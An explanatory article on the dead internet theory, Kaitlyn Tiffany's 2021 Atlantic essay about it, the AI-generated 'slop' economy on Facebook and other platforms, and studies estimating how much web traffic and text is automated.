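# Kaitlyn Tiffany on the dead internet theory, and its return with generative AI

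## The dead internet theory and Tiffany's 2021 essay

The dead internet theory is the claim that bots and machine-made content have replaced most human activity online, and that governments or companies arranged this to manipulate people. It developed on small anonymous forums around the end of the 2010s, and its best-known version is a forum post from January 2021. Kaitlyn Tiffany brought it to a general readership that summer in The Atlantic.

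Tiffany is a staff writer at the magazine, where she covers technology and culture, and has written a book on fandom. According to her publisher, Macmillan, she previously worked at Vox and at The Verge, where she started out writing about pop culture, fandom and online community.

A bot is a program that visits pages, posts or reacts online without a person performing each action. Some bots write posts, but a great many only fetch pages, and people who argue about the theory often fail to distinguish the two. Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, sound or video on request, and ChatGPT is the most familiar example. Engagement means users viewing, liking, commenting on or sharing a post. Platforms use engagement to decide what to show to more people, and advertisers pay for it, so people can make money by faking it.

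### The Agora Road post

The theory has no clear first author. People who have tried to trace it usually point to Wizardchan, an imageboard (a forum where mostly anonymous users post pictures and short messages). The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* places versions of it on 4chan, a much larger imageboard, from the late 2010s, while The Spectator's *The internet is dying and so are we* says it reached 4chan's paranormal board, /x/, in 2020. Old threads on such boards tend to disappear, so the early history will probably stay vague.

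In January 2021 someone using the name IlluminatiPirate gathered the material in a thread titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake" on Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, a small forum. Tiffany came across the thread that month. She calls the thread the "ur-text" for people interested in the idea in a passage of her essay reprinted in Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021).

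In much of the post, IlluminatiPirate complains that the internet feels "empty and devoid of people" and "entirely sterile" compared with the internet of about 2007, and that everything worth reading has collapsed into a handful of big sites. The internet supposedly died in 2016 or early 2017. The evidence was largely personal. Futurism's *Creepy Conspiracy Theory Claims the Internet “Died” Years Ago* quotes IlluminatiPirate on having seen "the same threads, the same pics, and the same replies" recur over the years, until it no longer seemed remarkable.

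From there the post moves to a cause. By Tiffany's summary, IlluminatiPirate believed that AI had made much of the "supposedly human-produced content" online and that bots had spread it, possibly with help from influencers in the pay of companies working with the government. The purpose was to control what people think and to get them to buy things. Then comes the line that nearly every later article repeats, in which the US government is engaged in "an artificial intelligence powered gaslighting of the entire world population". (To gaslight someone is to deceive them until they doubt their own grip on reality.)

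The post makes two claims. The first, the displacement claim, is that bots and machine-made content have crowded out human activity. IlluminatiPirate calls this the "setup". The second, the coordination claim, is that a government and its corporate partners did this together and on purpose. This is the thesis that the setup is meant to support, and it is what makes the post a conspiracy theory.

Either claim could be true without the other. Thousands of spammers could fill the internet with junk for their own profit without coordinating. A government could also run covert propaganda with a modest number of bots on an internet that was still overwhelmingly human. Evidence of automation therefore supports the first claim but gives very little support to the second. IlluminatiPirate calls the conclusion "entirely obvious" given the setup, but offers no document, witness or leak to connect the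 two claims.

The date is also a problem. Programs were already posting online in 2016, but nothing available to the public then could have written most of what people read online. OpenAI didn't release the first of its GPT language models, the line that later led to ChatGPT, until 2018. Keeping the original date means assuming a secret technology years ahead of the known one, so the displacement claim, as IlluminatiPirate dated it, depends on the coordination claim.

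It is also hard to say how many people believed the theory. Tiffany attributed its growing audience to discussion among "true believers, sarcastic trolls, and idly curious lovers of chitchat", in a sentence that The Week quotes. Robert Mariani, writing in The New Atlantis in 2023, read the theory as part sincere conspiracy theory and part creepypasta, a genre of horror stories that internet users write together and share as if true. He also wrote that it seems to explain why internet culture has gone stale, why the worst influencers rise to the top, and why online arguments run in such uniform cycles. Many people share these irritations but would never accept the theory's claim about the US government.

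### The "i hate texting" tweets

Tiffany (2021) opens *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* by asking the reader to search Twitter for the phrase "i hate texting" and scroll down. One account, with a glowing heart for a profile picture, has tweeted that it hates texting and just wants to hold your hand, and the tweet has 16,000 likes. Two accounts with pink orbs for profile pictures have also tweeted that they hate texting. One adds that it wants you to come and live with it, and has nearly 33,000 likes. The other adds that it wants to kiss you, and has more than 48,000.

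The usernames, colours and verbs vary slightly, but each tweet is about a person with a crush in the age of smartphones. Some Twitter users had begun to ask whether real people were posting the tweets, and Tiffany reports that they pointed to them as possible evidence for "a wild idea called 'dead-internet theory'". She defines the theory in its simplest form as the claim that artificial intelligence has almost entirely taken over the internet.

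It is a well-chosen example because it is hard to tell from the outside whether the accounts are bots. The tweets could come from a script filling in a template, from one person running several accounts by hand to build a following to sell to, or from actual teenagers who noticed that the format does well and copied it, as people on Twitter often do. The like counts don't settle the question, because the likes could come from bots or from tens of thousands of people who find texting tiresome. Even if all three accounts were bots, that wouldn't show what share of Twitter is automated or who is behind the automation.

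### What believers could point to

The theory's supporters had better material than the tweets. IlluminatiPirate cited the journalist Max Read's *How Much of the Internet Is Fake?*, which New York magazine published in December 2018. The article's answer was "a lot of it, actually".

Read starts with a criminal case in which the US Justice Department had charged eight people with taking $36 million from advertisers. The accused had infected 1.7 million computers with malicious software and used them to send fake visitors to fake websites, where the visitors "watched" real video ads. The bots faked clicks and mouse movements, and some first browsed other sites to pick up tracking cookies, as a human visitor would. Read then turns to the numbers the industry relied on. Small advertisers were suing Facebook for overstating how long people watched its videos. Facebook put the overstatement at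 60 to 80 percent, while the advertisers put it at 150 to 900 percent. Five thousand YouTube views could cost as little as $15.

The detail that believers liked best came from YouTube. According to a report on the trade in fake views carried by the New Straits Times (2018), YouTube at one point in 2013 had as much traffic from bots posing as people as from actual people. YouTube detects fakes by looking for abnormal behaviour. Some employees worried that once bots made up half or more of the traffic, the system would start to treat bot behaviour as normal and human viewers as fake. Engineers called this prospect "the Inversion".

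The story has problems as evidence for a dead internet. Engineers feared the Inversion, but neither report says it happened. The bad spell came three years before the internet's supposed death, and by 2018 YouTube said its teams worked to hold fake views below 1 percent of the total. That is the company's own figure, and it deserves some caution because YouTube would not disclose how many fake views it blocked each day. Still, the episode documents a market in which people buy fake views to look popular, and a platform trying to shut that market down, which it would have had little reason to do if it were part of the plot.

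Read borrowed the engineers' word and changed its meaning. He wrote that the internet passed the Inversion in 2018, though not "in some strict numerical sense". He meant that real things had begun to seem slightly fake, and fake things real. In an NPR interview, transcribed in Spokane Public Radio's *How Much Of The Internet Is Fake?* (2018), Read gave an example from that morning. A Twitter user was going viral for accusing Netflix of faking a wave of jokes about its film *Bird Box*. Read looked into it and found ordinary people who liked the film and wanted to joke about it.

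That example counts against the theory. The accuser looked at a crowd online and sensed that nobody was there, a feeling Tiffany later wrote about, but the accuser was mistaken. Such suspicion may well grow as fakery increases, but it can't be used to measure how much fakery there is, because people also suspect real users.

Read blamed the internet's fakeness on years of metrics-driven growth, systems that reward manipulation, and unregulated platform marketplaces, which together made it more sensible to be fake online than to be real. In his account, many people respond to the same incentives, and no one needs to be in charge. IlluminatiPirate used Read's examples for the setup but blamed a government plot instead of a business model.

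The other standard piece of evidence for the theory came from Imperva's *Bot Traffic Report 2016*. According to the report, bots made 51.8 percent of visits to websites in 2016, the year the internet supposedly died. Imperva, a security company that sells protection against bots, examined more than 16.7 billion visits to 100,000 randomly chosen domains on its own network between August and November 2016. It distinguished humans from bots by their technical fingerprints, addresses and behaviour.

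More than half sounds like displacement. The breakdown makes it sound a good deal less so:

- Bots that Imperva classed as bad, such as those that attack sites or pose as human visitors, made around 30 percent of visits, about the same as in each of the previous five years. The rest, something over a fifth of all visits, came from "good" bots, which index pages for search engines, check that sites are up, or carry content to apps.
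- The single most active bot of all belonged to Facebook's mobile app, with 4.4 percent of all traffic. It fetched web pages so that people could read them on their phones, which means that a slice of the bot traffic was there because humans were.
- On the least visited sites, those with ten human visitors a day or fewer, bots made 93.3 percent of visits. Bots crawl or attack a site whether or not anyone reads it, so an obscure page can have an almost wholly automated audience and a wholly human author.

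There was no jump in 2016 either. The bot share had dipped below half in 2015, for the first time in years, and the 2016 figure was only slightly above that of 2012. If a majority of bot visits is what makes an internet dead, it was dead by 2012, in the period that IlluminatiPirate looked back on as alive, or at least livelier. The more basic trouble is that Imperva counted visits, and the theory is about who writes the posts. A survey of visits can't tell anyone what share of tweets came from a program. (More recent bot-traffic figures are higher, and the same difficulty applies to them.)

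### Wrong, but feels true

Tiffany's disbelief in the coordination claim shows in how she retells it. In the passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she writes that the plotters' intention is "of course" to control our thoughts and get us to buy stuff. She also quotes Caroline Busta, the founder of the media platform New Models, who called the post's conspiratorial side a "paranoid fantasy" but agreed with its "overarching idea". Later writers sometimes credit "paranoid fantasy" to Tiffany, but the phrase is Busta's, and quoting it alone omits her agreement with the overarching idea.

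Tiffany's description of the platforms gives a better reason to doubt the plot than irony or a quotation does. The Swaddle's *What the ‘Dead Internet Theory’ Predicted About the Future of Digital Life* quotes her argument that platforms encourage users to repeat the same conversations and cycles of outrage, to the point where "people may find themselves acting like bots", responding on impulse to material that someone probably made to get that response. If she is right, the sameness that IlluminatiPirate noticed arises because people repeat what the platform rewards. The recurring threads and replies would then look much the same with no AI or government involved, so they can't count as evidence for either.

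A Boing Boing writer made a related point within weeks of the essay, arguing that there is no need to look for someone secretly in control when companies openly try to manipulate people into buying things.

Tiffany offers this as an observation and hedges it ("may", "in all likelihood"). She does not measure how much of the sameness comes from people and how much from programs. The observation also explains why her judgement of the theory is partly generous. She considers most online conspiracy theorists boring, gullible or driven by odd politics, but writes that "the dead-internet people kind of have a point" and grants the theory "a morsel of truth". Bots were common, people did buy and sell engagement, and Twitter users had no good way of telling which accounts belonged to people.

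"Wrong but feels true" comes from a headline, and editors often write those, so it may not match Tiffany's exact position. The phrase means that the theory is false as a description of the world but accurate, or at least recognisable, as a description of what it is like to be online.

The headline's verdict leaves open which part of the theory is wrong. The full theory combines the displacement claim with the coordination claim, so it fails if either is false. The headline is therefore consistent with the view that bots really had crowded out most people but nobody had planned it. Tiffany's "morsel" suggests that she thought displacement was partial, but she gives no number and no threshold past which she would change her mind. The headline also leaves open whether the feeling comes from bots that pass for people or from people who behave like bots. Better detection might help with the first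 problem but would do nothing for the second.

The Atlantic published Tiffany's essay on August 31, 2021. Its web address also gives the month as August, though several later accounts say September. The essay ran under two headlines, which some readers take for separate articles. The second was "Maybe You Missed It, but the Internet 'Died' Five Years Ago".

Tiffany's essay appeared fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 model could already produce fluent paragraphs, but outsiders had to join a waiting list to use it. Someone who wanted a crowd of fake accounts on Twitter would more likely have copied a tweet that worked and changed a word or two. The "i hate texting" tweets looked suspicious because the same sentence kept turning up with a different verb. An operator with a chatbot can now ask for a thousand lovesick tweets that share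 no wording.

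## Who floods social platforms with AI-generated posts, and why

Since 2023, researchers and reporters have often traced AI-generated posts back to their makers, mostly on Facebook, and have mostly found people trying to earn a living. If the coordination claim were true, such tracing should sooner or later lead to a government or one of its corporate partners. The posts are usually called AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated material published in bulk. Their makers practise engagement farming, which means posting whatever draws the most likes, comments and shares, either to earn money directly or to build an audience they can exploit later.

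### How engagement farming works

The best-known slop is "Shrimp Jesus", a series of images showing Christ with arms and a torso made of shrimps, which became notorious in March 2024. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook*, the page behind it had earlier shared clickbait links to a content farm, a website of ads and cheaply produced articles. AI images gave the page's owner a more effective way to attract users.

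A farmer must first build, buy or steal a page with followers. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein describe a page that had advertised a band's concerts since 2011 and had about 9,400 followers. In late December 2023 it changed its name to "Life Nature", began posting AI images, and gained more than 300,000 followers within about a week. The booking agent who ran it said someone had hacked it. Some of these sudden audiences are fake. DiResta told Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, that pages gaining 80,000 followers overnight were getting them from a click farm, a business that sells fake followers and likes.

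Next the owner types prompts into an image generator and adds a caption that has worked before. "Made it with my own hands" usually goes under a picture of a woodcarver with a carving. One post used it for an image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by smaller crabs, and drew 209,000 reactions. Pages post images in batches by subject, such as a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then perhaps sushi.

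Facebook's recommendation system then shows posts to people who don't follow the page. Such "unconnected" posts rose from 8 percent of feed views in mid-2021 to 24 percent in the third quarter of 2023, according to Meta figures that DiResta and Goldstein collected. A post that gets reactions reaches more people, and the page's owner makes more like it.

Page owners can make money in several ways. Facebook pays some of them for popular posts. Others put a link in the first comment to a site covered in ads, or offer to sell the nonexistent cabin or miniature cow in the picture. An owner can also keep building a large following, which is valuable to whoever controls the page next.

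Koebler compares the flood of AI-generated posts to a brute force attack, in which a hacker guesses a PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on. In 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack*, he argues that the slop-maker's real audience is the ranking algorithm. Each post is a guess at what the algorithm will promote, and a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. One Instagram video, of a creature that turns into a spider and then a nightmarish giraffe, had 362 million views when he wrote about it. One hit doesn't show how many attempts failed, but failures hardly matter under this strategy. Viewers don't have to like the posts, either. In a later article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *You Are Just a Guest on Meta's A.I.-Filled Platforms*, Koebler points out that lingering over a post in horror, or sending it to a friend in disbelief, also counts as engagement.

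He tested the recommendations with two new Facebook accounts. On one, he sought out AI images, liked them and commented on them, and within hours they made up at least 80 percent of the feed. That mostly shows how quickly the system responds to likes. On the other account, six of the first ten posts were AI spam, which is more telling, though it is a sample of only ten posts from one account.

### Who wrote "Amen"?

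The religious images have long columns of comments saying "Amen" or "Happy birthday". If bots wrote them, these posts are a small-scale example of the dead internet, with bots leaving approving comments on machine-made pictures.

During a months-long investigation, Koebler messaged about 300 people who had commented on bizarre AI images and got four replies. One person sent a thumbs-up and then withdrew it, and another said the account was "not fake" but ignored his further questions. Many of the profiles had shown no public activity for years, or had switched abruptly from family photographs to memes and AI images. One woman posted about her job and family only in Greenlandic, while her account commented on AI spam only in English. Koebler suspects that someone had hijacked such accounts without locking out their owners.

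That is decent evidence that many of the commenters weren't ordinary users, but not proof. Most of the commenters' profiles placed them in countries such as Thailand, Vietnam, Nigeria and Indonesia, and a person there who types "Amen" under a picture may not want to answer an American reporter's questions. Koebler counters that strangers usually reply to him on Facebook. Rohan Salmond, who writes about faith and internet culture, suspects that bots and hijacked accounts post the first "Amens" and real believers then join in. Insights' *Why are there so many AI images of Jesus on social media?* quotes this as Salmond's "own theory", and nobody seems to have tested it. Only Meta has the login records that could settle it.

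More plausible pictures clearly had a human audience. Under an AI-altered photograph of a half-built deck, Koebler found people who appeared to be carpenters arguing about whether the middle joist was safe.

### What DiResta and Goldstein found

DiResta was at the Stanford Internet Observatory at the time of the study, and Goldstein was at Georgetown University. They began by searching for captions that were repeated word for word, using CrowdTangle, a tool Meta then offered for tracking public posts. They then looked at pages that shared posts from the pages they had found or helped run the same groups. They also followed tips from Facebook users who hunt AI images as a hobby, and after a few days new examples began appearing in their own feeds. To decide whether a page used AI, they looked for mistakes such as a third hand, and for long runs of pictures in the typical style of one image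 generator. They included only pages that had posted at least 50 AI-generated images.

They ended up with 125 pages. In April 2024 the pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681, so a few very large pages pulled the mean up. Houses and cabins were the most common subject, on 43 pages, and 13 pages posted AI images of Jesus. One unlabelled picture of a kitchen, posted by a former cooking page, got 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts of the third quarter of 2023.

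DiResta and Goldstein sorted the pages into spam, scams and "other creators", whose pages showed no clear sign of manipulation. They judged that the owners were after "profit or clout, not ideology", though they interviewed none of them and say they can't be sure. In *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here's why* (2024), Goldstein told NPR's Shannon Bond that many pages had no clear financial motive. He said some might later turn to scams or politics, but he thought it more likely that most belonged to creators who had noticed that AI images attract an audience.

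The pages are not a representative sample of Facebook. Their captions were overwhelmingly in English, and owners who hid their use of AI well would have escaped notice. Searching for copied captions and shared administrators also finds coordinated pages more easily than isolated ones, so if anything the study should exaggerate coordination. It did find coordinated clusters, including six pages that declared themselves part of a "Pil&Pet Corporation", with operators in Armenia, Georgia and the United States and more than 400,000 followers between them. Other pages had no visible connection beyond similar captions and pictures. Even so, nothing in the study ties the 125 pages as a whole to one another, or to any government.

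### What the trade pays

In *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, Koebler (2024) found that some of the people behind the pages give lessons. In one Hindi-language video, the YouTuber Gyan Abhishek points at an AI image of a starving man covered in insects and says that Indian audiences are emotional and will share it. American viewers are more lucrative because advertisers pay more to reach them. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* adds that other sellers offer ready-made prompts on Telegram, and that some producers post hundreds of times a day.

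The YouTuber Abhishek claimed that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes. Another YouTuber, cited by Futurism, put it at $3 to $10. Both have an audience that wants to hear the work is lucrative, and their figures differ enough to cast doubt on both. One spammer showed an interviewer an earnings page with $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves. Influencers told 404 Media, for *Inside the economy of AI spammers getting rich*, that the rate on Instagram was around $100 to $120 per million views. One account that posted AI videos of the Los Angeles fires in January 2025 drew about 94 million views from roughly one day's posts, which would be worth about $10,000 at that rate.

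The later cases matter more for the coordination claim, because much of the content is political or historical and could easily pass for propaganda:

- In 2025 the BBC traced many AI-generated images of Holocaust victims to creators in Pakistan who worked together on how to profit from Meta's payment programme. One posted screenshots showing earnings of $20,000, which, as eWeek's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Flood Social Media, Causing Pain and Distorting History* notes, nobody could confirm.
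- ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes more than 100 Facebook pages and groups, run from Sri Lanka, that spread anti-migrant messages to British users, "seemingly purely for profit". ISD is a London think tank that studies extremism. The network had 1.6 million followers, and the influencer at its centre claims to have earned $300,000, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*.
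- Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, followed a network of 340 Facebook pages that invented news stories for readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe. It was coordinated, and its purpose was advertising revenue.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a man in Pakistan who posts Islamophobic AI slop for a British audience. He is a devout Muslim who also runs accounts sharing verses from the Quran. He said that one of his anti-Muslim pages brought in about $1,500 a month. That page would mislead readers about both his beliefs and who he works for.

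A similar surprise followed when X (formerly Twitter) began to show where accounts were based. 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* lists "MAGA Nadine" in Morocco and "Ivanka News" in Nigeria among the accounts that had posed as American. Some of the accounts were in Russia, and an account's location doesn't reveal who is paying for it. Koebler nonetheless calls the problem "fully decentralized" and blames it almost entirely on the platforms' own payment schemes.

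### What the platforms do about it, and what they want

The platforms, the corporate half of the supposed plot, do bear much of the responsibility. They recommend slop and pay for it, and *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) points out that they are also building AI tools for making more. When Koebler put his findings to Meta in 2024, a spokesperson replied that Meta encourages creators to use AI tools for "high-quality content" and acts against those who fake engagement, with or without AI.

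In December 2024 Connor Hayes, a Meta vice-president, told the Financial Times that Meta expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as accounts do, with biographies and profile pictures, and to post their own content. Users soon found a few AI profiles that Meta had launched in 2023, including "Liv", presented as a Black queer mother. After widespread ridicule, Meta deleted them in early January 2025, calling them an early experiment and citing a bug that stopped people from blocking them. But Bloomberg's *Maybe AI Slop Is Killing the Internet, After All* (2025) reports that Meta still envisions AI helping to create a substantial share of posts on Facebook and Instagram.

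The coordination claim is closest to true in this case, because a very large company did intend to fill its network with artificial people. But an executive announced the idea in a newspaper and the profiles had labels identifying them as AI, both of which a secret programme to make people doubt reality would presumably have avoided.

By 2026 several platforms were restricting what they paid for. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube terminated 16 channels in January, which together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, had examined 15,000 leading channels in late 2025 and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. It estimated that these channels earned a combined $117 million a year, according to Dömös (2026) in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*.

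In July YouTube tightened its rules on advertising income. According to the Taiwanese site TechNews, in *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！* (2026), a channel can no longer earn from ads if it mass-uploads repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative ones, or ones in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects. McClure (2026) explains in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* that YouTube still welcomes AI videos that follow the rules. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that YouTube also stopped paying for AI-generated music in December.

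Other companies have responded differently. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, lists a Pinterest setting that limits AI content, Snapchat's decision to stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, and limits on what X users can earn from AI deepfakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that platforms mostly extend existing rules, such as those on spam and scams, to cover AI content. It looks as though these competitors each welcomed AI content and are now trying, at different speeds, to reduce it.

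### State-linked operations

Governments run covert influence campaigns with generative AI, and these campaigns are the best evidence that believers in the dead internet theory have. Bloomberg describes Pravda, a Russian disinformation network that has published millions of articles on hundreds of new websites since Russia invaded Ukraine. Output on that scale resembles the internet IlluminatiPirate described, but the number of articles is a poor guide to how many people read them. Bloomberg suggests that the network may be writing for the crawlers that gather training data rather than for people, in the hope that chatbots will repeat its claims. It has had some success, as NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, found references to Pravda sites in the answers of leading chatbots.

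Early campaigns did badly with human readers. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had cut off five covert operations that used its models, with links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. OpenAI had an interest in finding that its products had done little harm, and it could rate only the operations it caught. Models have also improved a lot since then, so the rating is a weak guide to what a campaign could achieve now.

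Even a much more successful campaign would support only part of the coordination claim. It would show a government secretly using AI to manipulate people, but IlluminatiPirate described a single worldwide plot, not rival states running separate campaigns against each other's citizens.

### Why it can look like a plan

Hundreds of slop pages can post the same pictures with the same captions in the same month without anyone ordering it. Their owners copy the same viral posts, and many have bought the same guides or watched the same teachers. Like the ordinary users Tiffany described, they also repeat whatever the platform rewards. In reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop*, Koebler saw spammers who had done well with Jesus and dream homes turn to inspirational stories about Elon Musk. An influencer who teaches the method was making videos about channels for American audiences.

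A real plan should leave different evidence. The most direct would be payments or instructions from a government to the owners of otherwise unrelated pages. Leaked documents showing that a platform had knowingly protected such pages from its spam rules would be nearly as good.

Outsiders can also test whether pages are posting for profit or propaganda by watching what they do when a subject stops making money. Martin Degeling, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, told AFP that slop-makers have to "constantly switch topics" to keep drawing emotional responses (Malay Mail, 2025). A propagandist would keep posting the same message even at a loss. The test can mislead in single cases, since a patient operator could hide behind popular junk for years. But if hundreds of pages kept posting a shared message after it stopped being popular, that would be hard to explain by money.

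## How much online activity is automated

Figures quoted for how much of the internet is automated measure at least four different things: the share of requests to websites that come from bots, the share of new pages that AI wrote, the share of accounts that bots run, and the share of what people look at that a machine made. Companies and researchers have measured requests and pages reasonably well, but there is no sound figure for accounts or for what people look at.

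A page's share of bot traffic can differ widely from its share of AI content. Suppose someone writes a page about their garden, and in one day 40 people and 60 crawlers (bots that fetch pages to index or copy them) request it. The page has 60 percent bot traffic and no AI content. If a chatbot had written the page and only people had visited it, all of its content would be AI-generated and none of its traffic would come from bots.

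### Requests to websites

The best-known traffic figure comes from Imperva, which the French technology group Thales now owns. According to Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), bots generated 53 percent of web traffic in 2025, up from 51 percent in 2024. Bots that the company classes as bad generated 40 percent of all traffic, and other bots, such as search engine crawlers, generated 13 percent.

The report's chart of earlier years puts human traffic at 61 percent in 2016, which leaves 39 percent for bots, but Imperva's own report at the time put bots at 51.8 percent. The figures probably differ because the chart's series began at Distil Networks, which had different customers and which Imperva bought in 2019. The gap of about 13 points suggests that the estimated share of bots depends heavily on whose websites one measures. In the chart's series, the human share rose to 63 percent in 2019, after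 the internet had supposedly died, and has fallen every year since.

Thales draws on traffic to the sites it protects, whose owners may well have bought protection because bots were bothering them. Because it sells that protection, it has a commercial interest in alarming figures. The methodology statement in its press release (Thales, 2026) lists the teams that supplied the data but gives no sample size. In the report, Thales also says that the AI-driven requests it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day. It notes in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots that year, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

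Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, has a bigger sample. Belson (2025), in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, puts it at more than 81 million requests per second on average. Cloudflare's data give two very different answers:

- Bots made 57.4 percent of requests for web pages in early June 2026, according to figures that its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted and PPC Land reported. In March, Prince had predicted that bots would not overtake people until 2027.
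- Bots made 35.5 percent of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1 percent a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which took the data from Cloudflare's public statistics.

People can account for most web traffic if every request is counted, but a minority if only requests for pages are. When a person opens a page, the browser requests the page and then perhaps dozens of images, scripts and fonts, while a crawler often takes only the text. The page count seems closer to what most readers imagine by "visits". Cloudflare has a commercial interest too, since it sells tools for blocking crawlers and for charging them.

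AI companies account for some of the growth. In 2025 Google's crawler, which collects pages both for search and for AI training, made 4.5 percent of page requests on Cloudflare's network, and other AI bots made 4.2 percent. Belson reports that visits by the bot that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question peaked at 16 times their level at the start of the year. Like Facebook's app in Imperva's 2016 data, that bot acts on behalf of a person. Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) reported a 300 percent rise in AI bot activity over a year, but AI bots still made up about 1 percent of the bot traffic on its network.

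As with Imperva's 2016 figure, none of this shows who writes what people read online.

### The claim that AI writes half of new articles

The claim that AI now writes half the internet comes from Graphite, an agency that helps companies get found through search engines and chatbots. Its first study, in October 2025, covered 65,000 web addresses. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that AI-generated articles had briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and that the two had been roughly level since.

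Graphite's May 2026 update, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, uses 55,400 articles from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web. Graphite ran each article through three commercial AI detectors and averaged the results. Of the articles published in the first quarter of 2026, 49.9 percent were primarily AI-generated. The share had reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025.

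So "half the internet" means half of new English-language articles, and Graphite included only pages with a hidden label that identifies them to search engines as articles. Companies that publish in order to rank in search results have the most reason both to add the label and to have a chatbot write the text, so the sample probably overrepresents AI articles. It is less clear how Graphite's commercial interest might affect its findings, since it sells advice on search and argues that AI articles do badly there.

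*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from a broader sample. By the first half of 2025, about 35 percent of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The researchers drew monthly samples of newly archived English-language pages from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph on each page through a detector made by the company Pangram. Two of the researchers work at the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that does not sell AI detectors.

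Both figures are far below the forecast that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, which Axios found in a 2022 report by Europol, the EU's police agency.

### What a detector's flag is worth

All these estimates depend on software that guesses from patterns in the wording whether AI wrote a text. It misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text.

In another invented example, AI wrote 100 of 1,000 pages. A detector that catches 90 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones would flag 90 AI pages and 45 of the 900 human pages. That is 135 pages, or 13.5 percent of the total, and a third of those flags would be wrong. Human pages are so much more common that even a low error rate produces many false flags.

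Someone who knows both error rates can calculate the true share from the share flagged. The true share is the share flagged minus the false-flag rate (13.5 − 5 = 8.5), divided by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate (90 − 5 = 85), which gives 10 percent. A detector that nobody should use against an individual writer can therefore still give a decent estimate for the web as a whole, though its error rates on real web pages are hard to know.

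In Graphite's tests, its detectors wrongly flagged under 2 percent of articles published before ChatGPT as AI-generated. On average, they missed under 2 percent of 6,000 unedited articles that Graphite generated with recent models. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

### All pages, old and new

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of them. Most of the web is not new, however, and the share was 35 percent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and those are not a random sample.

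The Pew Research Center used a free version of Pangram's detector and did not correct for its errors. As a check, the researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial version. Pew reports that the two versions agreed in 96 percent of cases, but both classified almost all the pages as human-written, so they would have agreed about 90 percent of the time even if they had flagged pages at random at the same rates.

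The most ambitious estimate is more than twice Pew's. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million pages, in all languages, from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in the latest snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They measured false flags on snapshots from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They also used the free Pangram detector, set to flag 1 percent of human text, but it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from that period and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. Their statistical model corrects for false flags and for the AI text that the detector misses.

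| Source | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | 49.9%, "primarily" AI |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, first half of 2025 | about 35%, including AI-assisted |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages, July 2026 | 10%, uncorrected |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in any language, August 2026 | about 24%, corrected |

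The gap between the last two is wider than it appears in the table, because Visokay and colleagues put the figure for English-only pages at 32.8 percent. That is over three times Pew's figure from a month earlier, which came from the same archive and detector. Correcting for the detector's errors explains only a little of the difference. In tests, the detector caught about 72 percent of AI-generated English text, and Pew found that it flagged roughly 1 percent of old pages by mistake. Adjusting for both rates raises Pew's 10 percent to about 13 percent. The rest of the difference presumably comes from where each study set the detector's threshold and which text it tested. Visokay and colleagues used only the main text of each page and dropped pages where that text was under 500 characters.

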